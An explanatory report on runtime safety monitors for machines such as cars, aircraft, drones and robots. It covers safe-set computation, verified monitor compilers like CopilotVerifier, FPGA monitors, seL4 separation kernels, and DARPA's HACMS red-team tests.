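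The table compares these options, assuming 12 variables for the ellipsoid and 1,000 instructions for each step of the simulation. The Texas Instruments chip, which runs about 500 million instructions a second, would need 0.2 milliseconds for the simulation.

| Method | Storage | Work per check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | a few constants | about a dozen operations | exists only for simple motion |
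| Ellipsoid | about 360 bytes | about 160 multiplications | leaves out many safe states |
| Table with 3 variables | 16 KB | one lookup | coarse between grid points |
| Table with 8 variables | 4.9 TB | one lookup | does not fit |
| Simulation of 100 steps | the model of the machine | 100,000 instructions | prediction errors grow with time |

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) analyses each backup controller beforehand, then builds a safe region for the current situation while the machine is running. This is meant to limit computation on the small device and avoid the unnecessary interventions caused by using one precomputed region for every situation.

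*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) goes further and converts the safe set into a time budget in advance. Suppose a forklift cannot go faster than 2 m/s, and it is 3 metres further from a wall than its longest stopping distance. Whatever its controller does, the forklift stays in the safe set for at least 1.5 seconds. The small device can count down that time without a model of the forklift.

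A table can also store probabilities. In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019) do this for machines subject to random disturbances. They divide the states into a grid and work backwards, computing for each cell the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within one step, then within two, and so on. During operation, a supervisor rejects any command that would raise the estimated probability above a chosen limit. The probability grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee covers only a limited time.

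### How the ACAS Xu tables became neural networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Its developers computed a table of this advice beforehand, using a grid with seven variables: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. An early version of the table took up more than 2 GB, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware.

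In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. A later version used 45 small networks, which together took up less than 3 MB and would have fitted on the Texas Instruments chip.

The compression made verification much harder. An engineer can check a rule against a table by going through every entry, but a network also gives answers for the points between entries, and there are far too many of those to list. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units that pass a positive input through and turn a negative one into zero. For one network, a proof that separately treated every combination of units passing their input or outputting zero would have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

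*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, describes a solver for this problem. The solver separates the two cases of a unit only where the proof requires it. The team used it to prove, for example, that most of the networks never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. They also found cases where networks broke other expected rules.

Checking that each piece of advice follows the rules does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, one aircraft that follows advice instantly and another that flies straight, and still found encounters that end in a collision. The networks solved the memory problem, but checking them took years of research and showed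 that this version was unsafe.

### Simulating thousands of futures

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends *gatekeeper*, an earlier method that looks for the latest moment at which the machine can safely switch to its backup. The new method simulates many futures with random disturbances, because a single simulation shows only what happens if the wind and the machine behave exactly as predicted.

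In a test, a simulated F-16 had to fly as low and as fast as possible through a narrow canyon. The backup was to slow down and climb above the canyon walls. Three times a second, the program checked 25 possible moments for switching to the backup. For each, it simulated 256 flights that followed the main controller until that moment and the backup afterwards. It then chose the latest moment for which the estimated risk was low enough. If no moment qualified, it kept the one it had approved before.

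In 50 trials without this check, the aircraft got through safely 40% of the time, compared with 88% when the check was used. Average speed fell only from 200 to 194 m/s, and the backup was in control 13.9% of the time. Average computing time rose from 0.1 to 12.2 milliseconds.

The 12.2-millisecond time was for a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Each decision requires simulating 6,400 flights (25 × 256) of 100 steps each, or 640,000 steps. At 1,000 instructions per step, the Texas Instruments chip could easily simulate one flight, but all 6,400 would take about 1.3 seconds, four times the interval between decisions.

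The result also falls short of a guarantee. The researchers set the permitted risk to 5%, but 12% of the flights failed. The theorem behind the method requires a backup that provably keeps the aircraft safe, with high probability, once the aircraft has reached a known region. The researchers designed the F-16's backup by hand and did not formally verify it, because verification is difficult for such a complicated machine. The theorem also applies to each decision separately, so the risk can add up over a flight.

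### Stepping in too early

A monitor can avoid intervening too late by leaving a large margin, but then it interrupts the machine when there is no danger. In another experiment, Cherenson and colleagues varied the permitted risk for a simulated vehicle that had to drive around obstacles and could not stop. When the permitted risk was 5%, 88% of runs were safe and the vehicle reached its goal in about 7.5 seconds. At 1%, 96% were safe, but the backup was in control the whole time and the vehicle never reached its goal.

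The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter aircraft. If lift doors reopen for no reason, people can take the stairs. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly pulls up for no reason may switch the protection off, and one pilot in a study said a single such event would probably be enough.

The developers of Auto GCAS, a system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, measured when pilots would react on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it can prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore act within those 1.5 seconds.

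For some machines, that window is hard to find. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trained a network to predict when a walking humanoid robot can no longer recover from a push, at which point it hands control to a separate balancing controller. The monitor raised no false alarms during normal walking or gentle pushes and predicted every fall. Some robots fell anyway, partly because the simulation was highly random.

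Controllers that adapt to faults also make it harder to decide when to step in. Suppose a spacecraft's thruster starts pushing in the wrong direction. An adaptive controller can work out what has changed and compensate, but the spacecraft may turn the wrong way first. If the monitor intervenes then, it prevents the controller from recovering. The problem is worst with a *latching* monitor, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

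In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) found that a latching monitor could suppress a simulated spacecraft's adaptive controller, even though the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator. Shojaei therefore added a recovery deadline, so that the monitor takes over only if the controller fails to recover within a set time. With this change, the controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the monitor still caught the cases in which the controller did not recover.

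Shojaei sets the deadline with *split conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a separate set of test runs. In its basic form, an engineer who has recorded 99 recovery times and accepts a 5% error rate takes the 95th shortest as the deadline. A new recovery under the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of meeting it. The restriction to the same conditions is important because, for faults outside the range used in training, even a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time.

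A recovery deadline also depends on the machine's physical situation, because the monitor can wait only while the backup can still save the machine. A spacecraft far from any obstacle can turn the wrong way for a while without harm, but a car 41 metres behind another at 20 m/s has almost no time to spare, however good its controller is at recovering.

### What every method assumes

All these methods need a model of how the machine moves. For the following distance, the model assumes the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² or more. On a wet road where it manages only 3 m/s², the minimum distance rises from 40.4 to 58.8 metres, and a monitor that still assumes 4 m/s² intervenes 18 metres too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports a similar problem with a method that kept the machine safe in simulation but needed extra margins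 on real hardware to account for effects missing from its model.

A designer can reduce how much of the machine's behaviour needs an accurate model. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires one only for the machine in its recovery mode. The main controller may do things nobody has modelled, as long as the monitor switches to recovery mode while recovery is still possible.

The methods also assume limits on disturbances such as wind, slopes and worn brakes. If engineers know the largest possible disturbance, they can check a tube of possible paths around the predicted one, or shrink the safe set by a margin. Without such a limit, no margin is certain to be enough. When Cherenson and colleagues gave their simulated vehicle random disturbances, the original gatekeeper, which simulates a single future and ignores disturbances, kept it safe in only 16% of runs, compared with 96% for their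 version.

Finally, the sensors have to be accurate. If the rear car in the RSS example travels at 20 m/s but its sensor reads 18, the formula gives 29.4 metres instead of 40.4, so the monitor lets the car get 11 metres too close even though its arithmetic is correct. If the error is known to be at most 10%, the monitor can allow for it by using the highest speed that fits the reading. This doesn't work if the error could be any size, and such an error can make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it relies on and does not intervene if it finds a fault.

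## How is a small monitor proved correct, and what does the proof leave out?

A monitor protects a machine only if the program on the chip carries out the rule correctly. One wrong comparison sign can make the monitor allow an unsafe action, even if the stopping distances were analyzed carefully. A computer-checked proof that the program matches the written rule can exclude such mistakes.

*Verification* means proving that a monitor follows its written rule, which is a separate task from *validation*, finding out whether that rule is the right one for the machine. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses verification for Copilot, the monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers.

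### From a rule to a program

In Copilot, an engineer describes *streams*, sequences with one value for each time step. Scott and colleagues explain the language with a thermostat. Its input is a stream of bytes from a temperature probe, where 0 stands for −50 °C and 255 for 100 °C. Another stream converts the bytes to degrees, and a third averages five temperatures so that one noisy reading counts for less. The *trigger* `heaton` fires when the average is below 18 °C, and a second trigger, `heatoff`, fires when it is above 21 °C. The average starts with five made-up temperatures of 19.5 °C, so it has a value from the first step.

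Copilot first checks that every stream depends only on a fixed number of past values, which keeps the monitor's memory constant. It then generates a program in C, which can be compiled for almost every microcontroller. The program keeps the five temperatures in a *ring buffer*, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. The array takes 20 bytes, and an index marks the oldest entry.

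The surrounding software calls a function named `step` once per time step. The function computes the average, calls a trigger function if the average is outside the limits, stores the new temperature and moves the index on by one. It has no loops and no recursion, so it always finishes. If the probe first sends the bytes 150 and 95, which stand for 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C, the program does the following:

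| Call of `step` | Average it checks | Trigger | Temperature it then stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.5 °C | none | 38.2 °C |
| Second | 23.2 °C | `heatoff` | 5.9 °C |
| Third | 20.5 °C | none | the next reading |

The engineer has to supply the trigger functions, such as a few lines of code that open or close a relay, because Copilot does not generate them.

### Keeping the rule and the program in step

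A careful reader can compare the thermostat's rule with its C program by eye, but most real monitors are much more complicated. Scott and colleagues, who work mainly at NASA and the software company Galois, built CopilotVerifier to automate the comparison. It runs alongside the Copilot compiler and produces a new proof for each monitor. This approach is called translation validation, and other researchers have used it on the machine code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

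The proof establishes a *bisimulation*. Two systems are bisimilar if they start in matching states and every step takes matching states to matching states, with the same visible actions on both sides. For the thermostat, let $s_n$ be the stream's value at position $n$, $b$ the ring buffer and $p$ the index of its oldest entry. The rule and the program match at step $n$ if

$$b[(p+i) \bmod 5] = s_{n+i} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

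At the start, the verifier only has to confirm that all five entries are 19.5, which gives five small proof goals. For the step, it assumes that the two sides match at an arbitrary $n$ and runs both once, with symbols in place of temperatures. The new temperature overwrites $b[p]$, and $p$ moves on by one. Read from the new $p$, the buffer now holds $s_{n+1}$ to $s_{n+5}$, so the two sides match again. Because $n$ was arbitrary, they match after any number of steps.

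An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, proves each goal by showing that no values could make it false. The thermostat's step produces 44 goals. Ten compare stored values, thirty check that the program never reads or writes outside the array, and four check that the triggers fire at the same steps with the same arguments. The average depends on five bytes, which have about 1.1 trillion combinations. The proof uses symbols in place of specific values, so it covers every combination without testing each one.

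The verifier also checks for operations that C leaves undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. By default, it rejects any program that could perform one. An engineer can declare that an input never gets that large, but the verifier then assumes the declaration is true, so someone has to check it separately.

CopilotVerifier has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 lines that the team added to an existing Copilot library. The team finished the project in just under a year, largely because it could build on existing solvers and analysis tools.

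It also found errors. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports about Copilot, all since fixed, which cover unsafe memory access, incorrect C code and mismatches between the two languages. In one case, the function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero in the generated C program, although Copilot defines the sign of zero as 0. A monitor that used this function to check whether a robot was moving forwards would have treated a stationary robot as a moving one. Copilot's developers also test the compiler with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

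The team has used the verifier on monitors that flew in drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying them, the team supplemented the proof with randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash, and with tests and measurements to show that they stayed within time and memory limits.

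### What the proof takes for granted

A proof of this kind replaces trust in the Copilot compiler with trust in several other things:

- Clang, a widely used compiler, translates the C program into an intermediate code, and the verifier analyses that code instead of the C text. It does so at Clang's lowest optimisation setting. Engineers who choose a higher setting for the version they install rely on Clang to optimise correctly.
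- A library called Crucible turns the intermediate code into formulas, and a Copilot library does the same for the rule. If either library describes an operation wrongly, the solver proves something about a slightly different program.
- By default, the verifier treats floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part, as unknown functions. It proves that the rule and the program apply the same operations in the same order. It does not prove that rounding is harmless, so a rounded distance could fall on the wrong side of a limit in both.
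- The verifier replaces the trigger functions with stand-ins that record when the program would call them. The real functions must not overwrite the monitor's memory, and the proof does not show that `heatoff` turns the heating off.
- The solver could have a bug of its own. CopilotVerifier works with four different solvers, so an auditor can repeat the proof with another one.

The verifier's treatment of floating-point numbers can also make it reject a correct program. The thermostat multiplies each byte by 150/255. If the engineer writes this division as an operation on streams, Clang calculates the result when it compiles the program. The rule then contains a division that the compiled program lacks, and the proof may fail. Engineers have to rewrite the rule until its operations match the program's.

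### A verified compiler

Engineers can remove the C compiler from this list by using CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that compilation preserves the behaviour of C programs. They do not need a new proof for each program.

| | CopilotVerifier | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | from the Copilot rule to Clang's intermediate code | from the C program to assembly code |
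| How often it is needed | once for every monitor | once for the compiler |
| Effort to build | just under a year | several people over several years |
| Main practical limit | sometimes fails on correct programs | supports only some types of chip |

CompCert would not have caught the sign error, because the error arose in the translation from Copilot to C, and a correct C compiler would have preserved it. CopilotVerifier catches such errors but stops before the final machine code, so the two tools cover different parts of the translation.

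Copilot's developers have experimented with CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of the chips their users had. CompCert has since added support for RISC-V and AArch64, and Scott and colleagues plan to try it again. They expect that using it will remove the need to trust the C compiler, though the current CopilotVerifier would still use Clang to read the C program.

Vélus is a verified compiler that translates Lustre, one of the languages on which Copilot was originally based, all the way to assembly code. It builds on CompCert, and its developers proved each translation step by hand in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Scott and colleagues judged that adapting Vélus to Copilot would take considerable resources. Checking each monitor separately was the sensible choice for a team with one language to support and one year to work, although AI-written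 proofs could make a verified compiler more practical.

### Monitors built as circuits

A monitor can be a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. Such a monitor need not share processor time or memory with the control software. Engineers can write monitors for FPGAs in RTLola, a stream language much like Copilot. According to *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025), they can run an RTLola rule in an interpreter or compile it into an ordinary program or a circuit description.

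A circuit's storage must be fixed in advance, but a rule about "the average height over the last two minutes" may cover an unknown number of readings. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) solve this in *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* by dividing the two minutes into intervals. If the rule needs a new average every second, the circuit keeps one sum and one count for each of the 120 seconds. At 100 readings a second, it stores 120 pairs of numbers instead of 12,000 readings. This works for sums, counts, maxima and averages because their partial results can be combined.

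In one test, a monitor for a simulated drone checked, among other things, whether GPS readings arrived often enough and whether the measured speed agreed with the change in position. Its circuit used about a fifth of the logic on a small FPGA and took 4.28 microseconds to process a reading. The prototype could handle only whole numbers.

Circuits can also check many rules at once. In another test, Baumeister and colleagues compared two versions of a monitor with hundreds of independent rules. The version that evaluated them one after another took about 44 microseconds and lost 89% of the data at the highest input rate. The parallel version was no larger, but it took less than 4 microseconds and lost none.

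*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes monitors for superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. The table compares these with the monitor for the simulated drone.

| RTLola monitor | Storage | Power when idle | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 3,036 bits | 0.12 W | 1.62 W |
| superARTIS, virtual fence with 12 sides | 2,853 bits | 0.15 W | 1.87 W |
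| superARTIS, GPS checks | 4,792 bits | 0.16 W | 2.09 W |
| superARTIS, GPS against motion sensor | 3,441 bits | 0.15 W | 1.91 W |

Even the largest monitor needs less than 600 bytes. When the team replayed logs from earlier missions, the fence monitor detected all twelve crossings. The replay was realistic because these monitors only raise alarms, so having one on board would not have changed the helicopter's recorded data. A monitor that intervenes would need a different test.

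Simple rules take up even less of the chip. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) reports that one rule written in TeSSLa, a related language, used 316 bits of storage and less than 2% of the logic on the same small FPGA.

The analysis that accompanies an RTLola circuit gives its memory and power needs before installation. Proving that the circuit computes exactly what the rule requires is a separate step, as it is for Copilot's C programs.

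### An error below the proof

R2U2, a monitoring tool from Iowa State University, has a fixed engine that reads rules as data, whereas Copilot and RTLola compile each rule into a new program or circuit. Engineers can therefore change an R2U2 rule without rebuilding the engine, which is useful for equipment already in space.

One such machine is Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Its control system could not distinguish a faulty position sensor in the knee from a dangerously high force on the joint, so the robot froze until ground controllers found the cause. A monitor had to fit in the space left on an FPGA next to the knee, and R2U2 was too large. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues redesigned R2U2's algorithms around shared queues that hold intermediate results. The new version fit, and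 on Robonaut2 hardware borrowed from NASA it distinguished the faults without false alarms.

Kempa and colleagues also proved the new algorithms correct, but they assumed that reading from and writing to the queues worked. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier later tried to prove the queue operations correct and found several errors. For example, a queue with room for one result always appeared empty, so the monitor could never read what it had stored. Later releases fixed some of the errors, but version 3.0 still gave each queue two more places than it should have needed, which hid the remaining problem.

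Aurandt and colleagues corrected the queues and rewrote the engine in Rust, a language whose safe subset prevents many memory errors. They proved all of its basic operations correct by hand and used a verification tool to check the code of 25 of them. Verifying a general engine is harder than verifying one compiled monitor, but the work need not be repeated for every new rule.

### Whether the rule is right

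If a rule is wrong, a correct translation of it will be wrong too. Suppose the wire to the thermostat's probe breaks and the input reads 0, which stands for −50 °C. If the four earlier temperatures were 19.5 °C, the average falls to 5.6 °C and `heaton` fires. The heating then stays on for as long as the wire is broken, however hot the room gets. CopilotVerifier would still report success, because the C program matches the rule. The engineer should have added a trigger for temperatures that no room could have.

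In their superARTIS work, Baumeister and colleagues illustrate RTLola with a short rule that calculates the helicopter's position from its acceleration and raises an alarm if the result differs from the GPS position by more than half a metre. But a constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² builds up to a position error of half a metre in ten seconds, so the alarm would soon sound on a healthy helicopter. The team's full rule avoids this by comparing averages over ten seconds.

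RTLola's interpreter lets engineers find such problems by running a rule on recorded data before they compile it. Copilot also lets them prove properties of the rule, for instance that two triggers never fire together. With either tool, someone still has to think of possible faults, such as a broken wire.

### A proof about the whole machine

For some monitors, part of validation can be a proof. If engineers can describe how the machine moves, they can prove that switching to the backup under a given rule keeps the machine within its limits. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) did this for the Simplex architecture in PVS, a proof assistant used at NASA. They describe the machine in a logic that combines the discrete steps of software with continuous motion.

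Their framework treats the main controller as a black box, which may be a neural network. Let $S$ be the safety requirement, $M$ the condition under which the controller may stay in charge, and $G$ a condition from which the backup can keep the machine safe. The monitor checks $M$ at least once every $\tau$ seconds. To prove that $S$ always holds, an engineer has to prove three things:

1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
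2. While the controller is in charge, $S$ continues to hold until the next check, and if $M$ has failed by then, $G$ holds.
3. Once $G$ holds, the backup maintains $S$ for as long as it runs.

The second condition must account for everything the controller could do between two checks. Slagel and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that starts from rest and must brake before it gets too close to a wall. The only fact needed about the controller is that it never accelerates the vehicle at more than $A$. The backup brakes the vehicle at the same rate, $A$.

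Suppose the vehicle must stop within 100 metres and $A$ is 4 m/s². If the controller accelerates as hard as it can for 5 seconds, the vehicle covers 50 metres and reaches 20 m/s. It then needs another 50 metres to stop, which is all that remains. If the monitor left more than 5 seconds between checks, the backup could come too late. For a distance $L$, the longest permissible interval is

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{L}{A}}$$

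Slagel and colleagues discovered that they needed this limit while working on the proof. A practical monitor would check far more often, because at the maximum interval the backup would have to take over at the first check.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, extends the framework to drones and lets the backup return control to the main controller. In one example, a drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by moving sideways. Accelerating at 4 m/s², it needs 3 seconds to move the required 18 metres, so the interval between checks must be shorter than 3 seconds. The team proved that the drone always keeps a safe distance from the other aircraft. Their proof about returning control is weaker. It shows that the system *can* get back to a state where the main controller may resume, but doesn't show that it always will.

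Like the methods for finding the safe set, these proofs depend on an accurate model of the machine and accurate sensors, and both papers leave out the difficulties of real deployment. Even the black box must stay within its acceleration limit. Something outside the controller has to guarantee this, such as the motor's maximum force, which might not be enough on a steep downhill road.

The PVS proof also does not cover the monitor's code. CopilotVerifier does, but it does not cover the machine's motion. An engineer who used both would still have to show that the condition $M$ in the model is the same as the rule in Copilot. ModelPlex, another tool, narrows this gap. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how it turns a model written in the same kind of logic into verified monitors, which check the controller's decisions and whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes.

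Timing is another gap between the two proofs. The braking proof holds only if the monitor checks the vehicle at least every $\tau$ seconds, but a time step in Copilot has no fixed length. CopilotVerifier proves that each call of `step` behaves correctly, however much time passes between calls. The timer and the software that call `step` are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and engineers have to establish separately that the calls come on time.

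## What stops the monitored software from disabling its monitor?

A monitor that engineers have proved correct can still fail if the controller can interfere with it. The controller might take so much processor time that the monitor runs late or not at all. It might overwrite the monitor's program or data, or send commands to the actuators by a path that bypasses the monitor. These failures can all happen by accident. For example, an endless loop can use up the processor time the monitor needs, and a program that writes past the end of an array can corrupt the monitor's memory.

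The defence depends on whether the monitor and the controller share a processor.

| Failure | Defence on a shared processor | Defence with a separate processor |
|---|---|---|
| The controller takes all the processor time | the operating system limits each program's time | the monitor has its own processor |
| The controller overwrites the monitor | the operating system gives each program its own memory | the monitor has its own memory |
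| The controller reaches the actuators by another path | only the monitor may write to the motor's control registers | the only wire to the motors runs through the monitor |

Software can still bypass a monitor on a separate chip if its commands can reach the machine by another path. The control units in many cars share a network, the CAN bus. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers at the University of Washington exploited weaknesses in this network to get into almost any of a car's control units. They could disable the brakes whatever the driver did. A monitor that checked only one unit's commands would have missed those that another unit sent straight to the brakes.

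### Sharing a processor

Manufacturers put several programs on one processor because each extra processor needs space, power and wiring. Lyons and Heiser mention in *It's Time* (2016) that top-end cars had reached 100 processors some years earlier.

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A separation kernel does little except divide the processor into *partitions* and keep the programs in them apart. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) says that it must prevent programs in one partition from changing another partition's data, controlling its devices or affecting the service it gets from the processor. It must also limit communication between partitions to authorised channels and stop failures from spreading. The survey covers twenty such kernels. Those with a published size all have fewer than about 10,000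 lines of code, and the smallest has about 3,000.

Kernels usually separate memory with a *memory management unit*, a circuit that translates every address a program uses into a physical address, using tables that only the kernel can change. If the controller's table has no entry for the monitor's memory, the controller cannot access it. Software often controls a motor by writing to particular addresses, so the kernel can protect the actuators in the same way, by entering those addresses only in the monitor's table.

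A different mechanism guarantees the monitor time on the processor. In avionics, kernels usually follow ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between a separation kernel and the aircraft's applications. Engineers fix a timetable in advance. In a cycle of 100 milliseconds, for example, the monitor might get the first 10 and the controller the other 90. When a slot ends, a hardware timer returns the processor to the kernel, even if the controller is stuck in a loop. The monitor therefore always runs on time, but it may wait 90 milliseconds to react to a new reading, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.8 metres.

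Fixed slots also waste a lot of processor time. Lyons and Heiser give the example of a drone whose flight control runs every 100 milliseconds. It normally needs 10 milliseconds but can need up to 70. Mission planning and related programs normally need 200 milliseconds per second and at most 500. Together, flight control and these programs normally need 300 milliseconds per second, but slots for the worst case would take 1,200, more than the 1,000 available.

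Giving flight control the highest priority doesn't solve the problem either. A network in the drone can deliver a packet of sensor data every 12.5 microseconds and doesn't store packets. If the program that reads them has to wait for flight control, the drone loses data even on a normal run.

A better solution is to let the network program interrupt flight control, but only within a strict time budget. If the network program may use 2 microseconds in every 10, flight control still gets 80% of the processor. Its longest run then takes 87.5 milliseconds instead of 70, which still meets the deadline, provided that switching between programs takes almost no time. Mission planning has to wait when there isn't enough time for everything.

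### What the seL4 proofs cover

Lyons and Heiser built such budgets into seL4, a small kernel that a research group in Sydney had proved correct in 2009. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The first proof covered 8,500 lines of code, took 11 person-years and was itself 200,000 lines long. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

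The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several results that build on each other:

- The C code does exactly what the specification describes. This also rules out crashes and common errors such as writing past the end of an array.
- The specification keeps programs isolated. A program cannot change data without permission (*integrity*), interfere with another program's access to its resources (*availability*) or learn another program's data without permission (*confidentiality*).
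- The machine code does what the C code does. As with CopilotVerifier, a tool checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A safety monitor needs integrity and availability more than confidentiality, since it usually has few secrets. Both depend on how engineers set up the system. seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, which are unforgeable permissions for a particular piece of memory, device or communication channel. If an engineer gives the controller a capability for the motor's registers, the controller can bypass the monitor even though seL4 is working correctly.

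The kernel also never sets aside memory on a program's behalf. When a program's request takes up kernel memory, the program has to supply that memory from its own share, so the controller cannot use up the monitor's share.

How much of this holds depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and the proofs completed in summer 2026 by Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification.

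| Processor and version | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, one configuration | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | yes, since June 2026 | no | no |

An engineer therefore still has to choose between proved isolation and time budgets. The versions with proved isolation can use a fixed timetable, much like the one in ARINC 653. Until June 2026, engineers had to build this timetable into the kernel and couldn't change it while the system ran. Proofcraft has since verified a way to load new timetables, so a machine can use long slots while it starts up and short ones once it is moving.

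These proofs cover only one processor core. Most chips that run a robot's main software have several, and Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design with a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

To show that the monitor always runs on time, engineers also need to know the longest the kernel itself can take. Researchers had worked this out for seL4 by 2011. But Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take, and the analysis tool lost its maintainers. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, says the analysis became unusable in about 2017. Work to restore it is under way on RISC-V.

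### What the proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the kernel that people have reviewed but not proved, including about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. A controller could in principle damage the monitor's data this way without permission to write to it.

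For a machine with a learned controller, the assumption about devices may matter most. Cameras, network cards and graphics processors often write to memory without going through the processor's memory management unit. Some chips have a second unit that restricts these devices, but none of the verified configurations covers it. Engineers who run a neural network on a graphics processor alongside an seL4 monitor have to establish separately that the graphics processor cannot write to the monitor's memory.

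The confidentiality proof does not cover *timing channels* either. A program can sometimes infer another program's secrets from how long its own operations take, for example when both use the same fast memory. Leaking an encryption key this way would matter more than leaking a speed limit.

The seL4 Foundation reports no case since 2009 in which verified code departed from its specification, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the startup code. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the release of seL4 17.0.0 followed an audit of the unverified code. Anthropic reported some of the problems, and the Foundation advised users to upgrade.

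### Why few machines use seL4

Some NIO electric cars have used seL4 since 2024, and so have military aircraft. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) concede in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* that seL4 is still not widely deployed, more than a decade after its verification. They call it the assembly language of operating systems. It has no file system, networking or device drivers, and companies seem to have abandoned several projects after a few years because building these parts takes rare expertise.

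LionsOS is an operating system made of small modules that seL4 isolates from each other. A second-year student wrote its driver for one type of network hardware in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Small modules should also be easier to verify, because the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a module into ten equal, independent parts would ideally cut the total effort to a tenth, though real parts also need specifications for how they interact. LionsOS itself is not yet verified.

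seL4 also needs a full memory management unit, which the Texas Instruments safety chip lacks. seL4 therefore suits a larger processor that runs the monitor alongside complicated software, while a chip as small as the Texas Instruments one can be left to run only the monitor.

### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The best-known test of seL4 on moving machines was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA reports that at the start of the project a red team, a group hired to attack the vehicles, could take over their systems remotely.

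Engineers added a computer running seL4 to the quadcopter to handle communication and encryption. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the computer also ran an untrusted copy of Linux, which the engineers provided for the red team to attack. The red team could also use an unprotected Wi-Fi connection. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the attackers could interrupt the cameras but could not reach the interface to the flight controls or the part that handled authentication and encryption.

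The red team came from two outside organisations, Draper and AIS, and attacked the software at the end of each 18-month phase. By May 2016, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016), the red team had not broken into anything the HACMS team had developed.

The helicopter's weak point was a USB port for storing flight data. The red team wrote a virus that could enter through the port and also attacked through the camera software. The final attacks, carried out in flight with test pilots on board, disrupted some of the helicopter's subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

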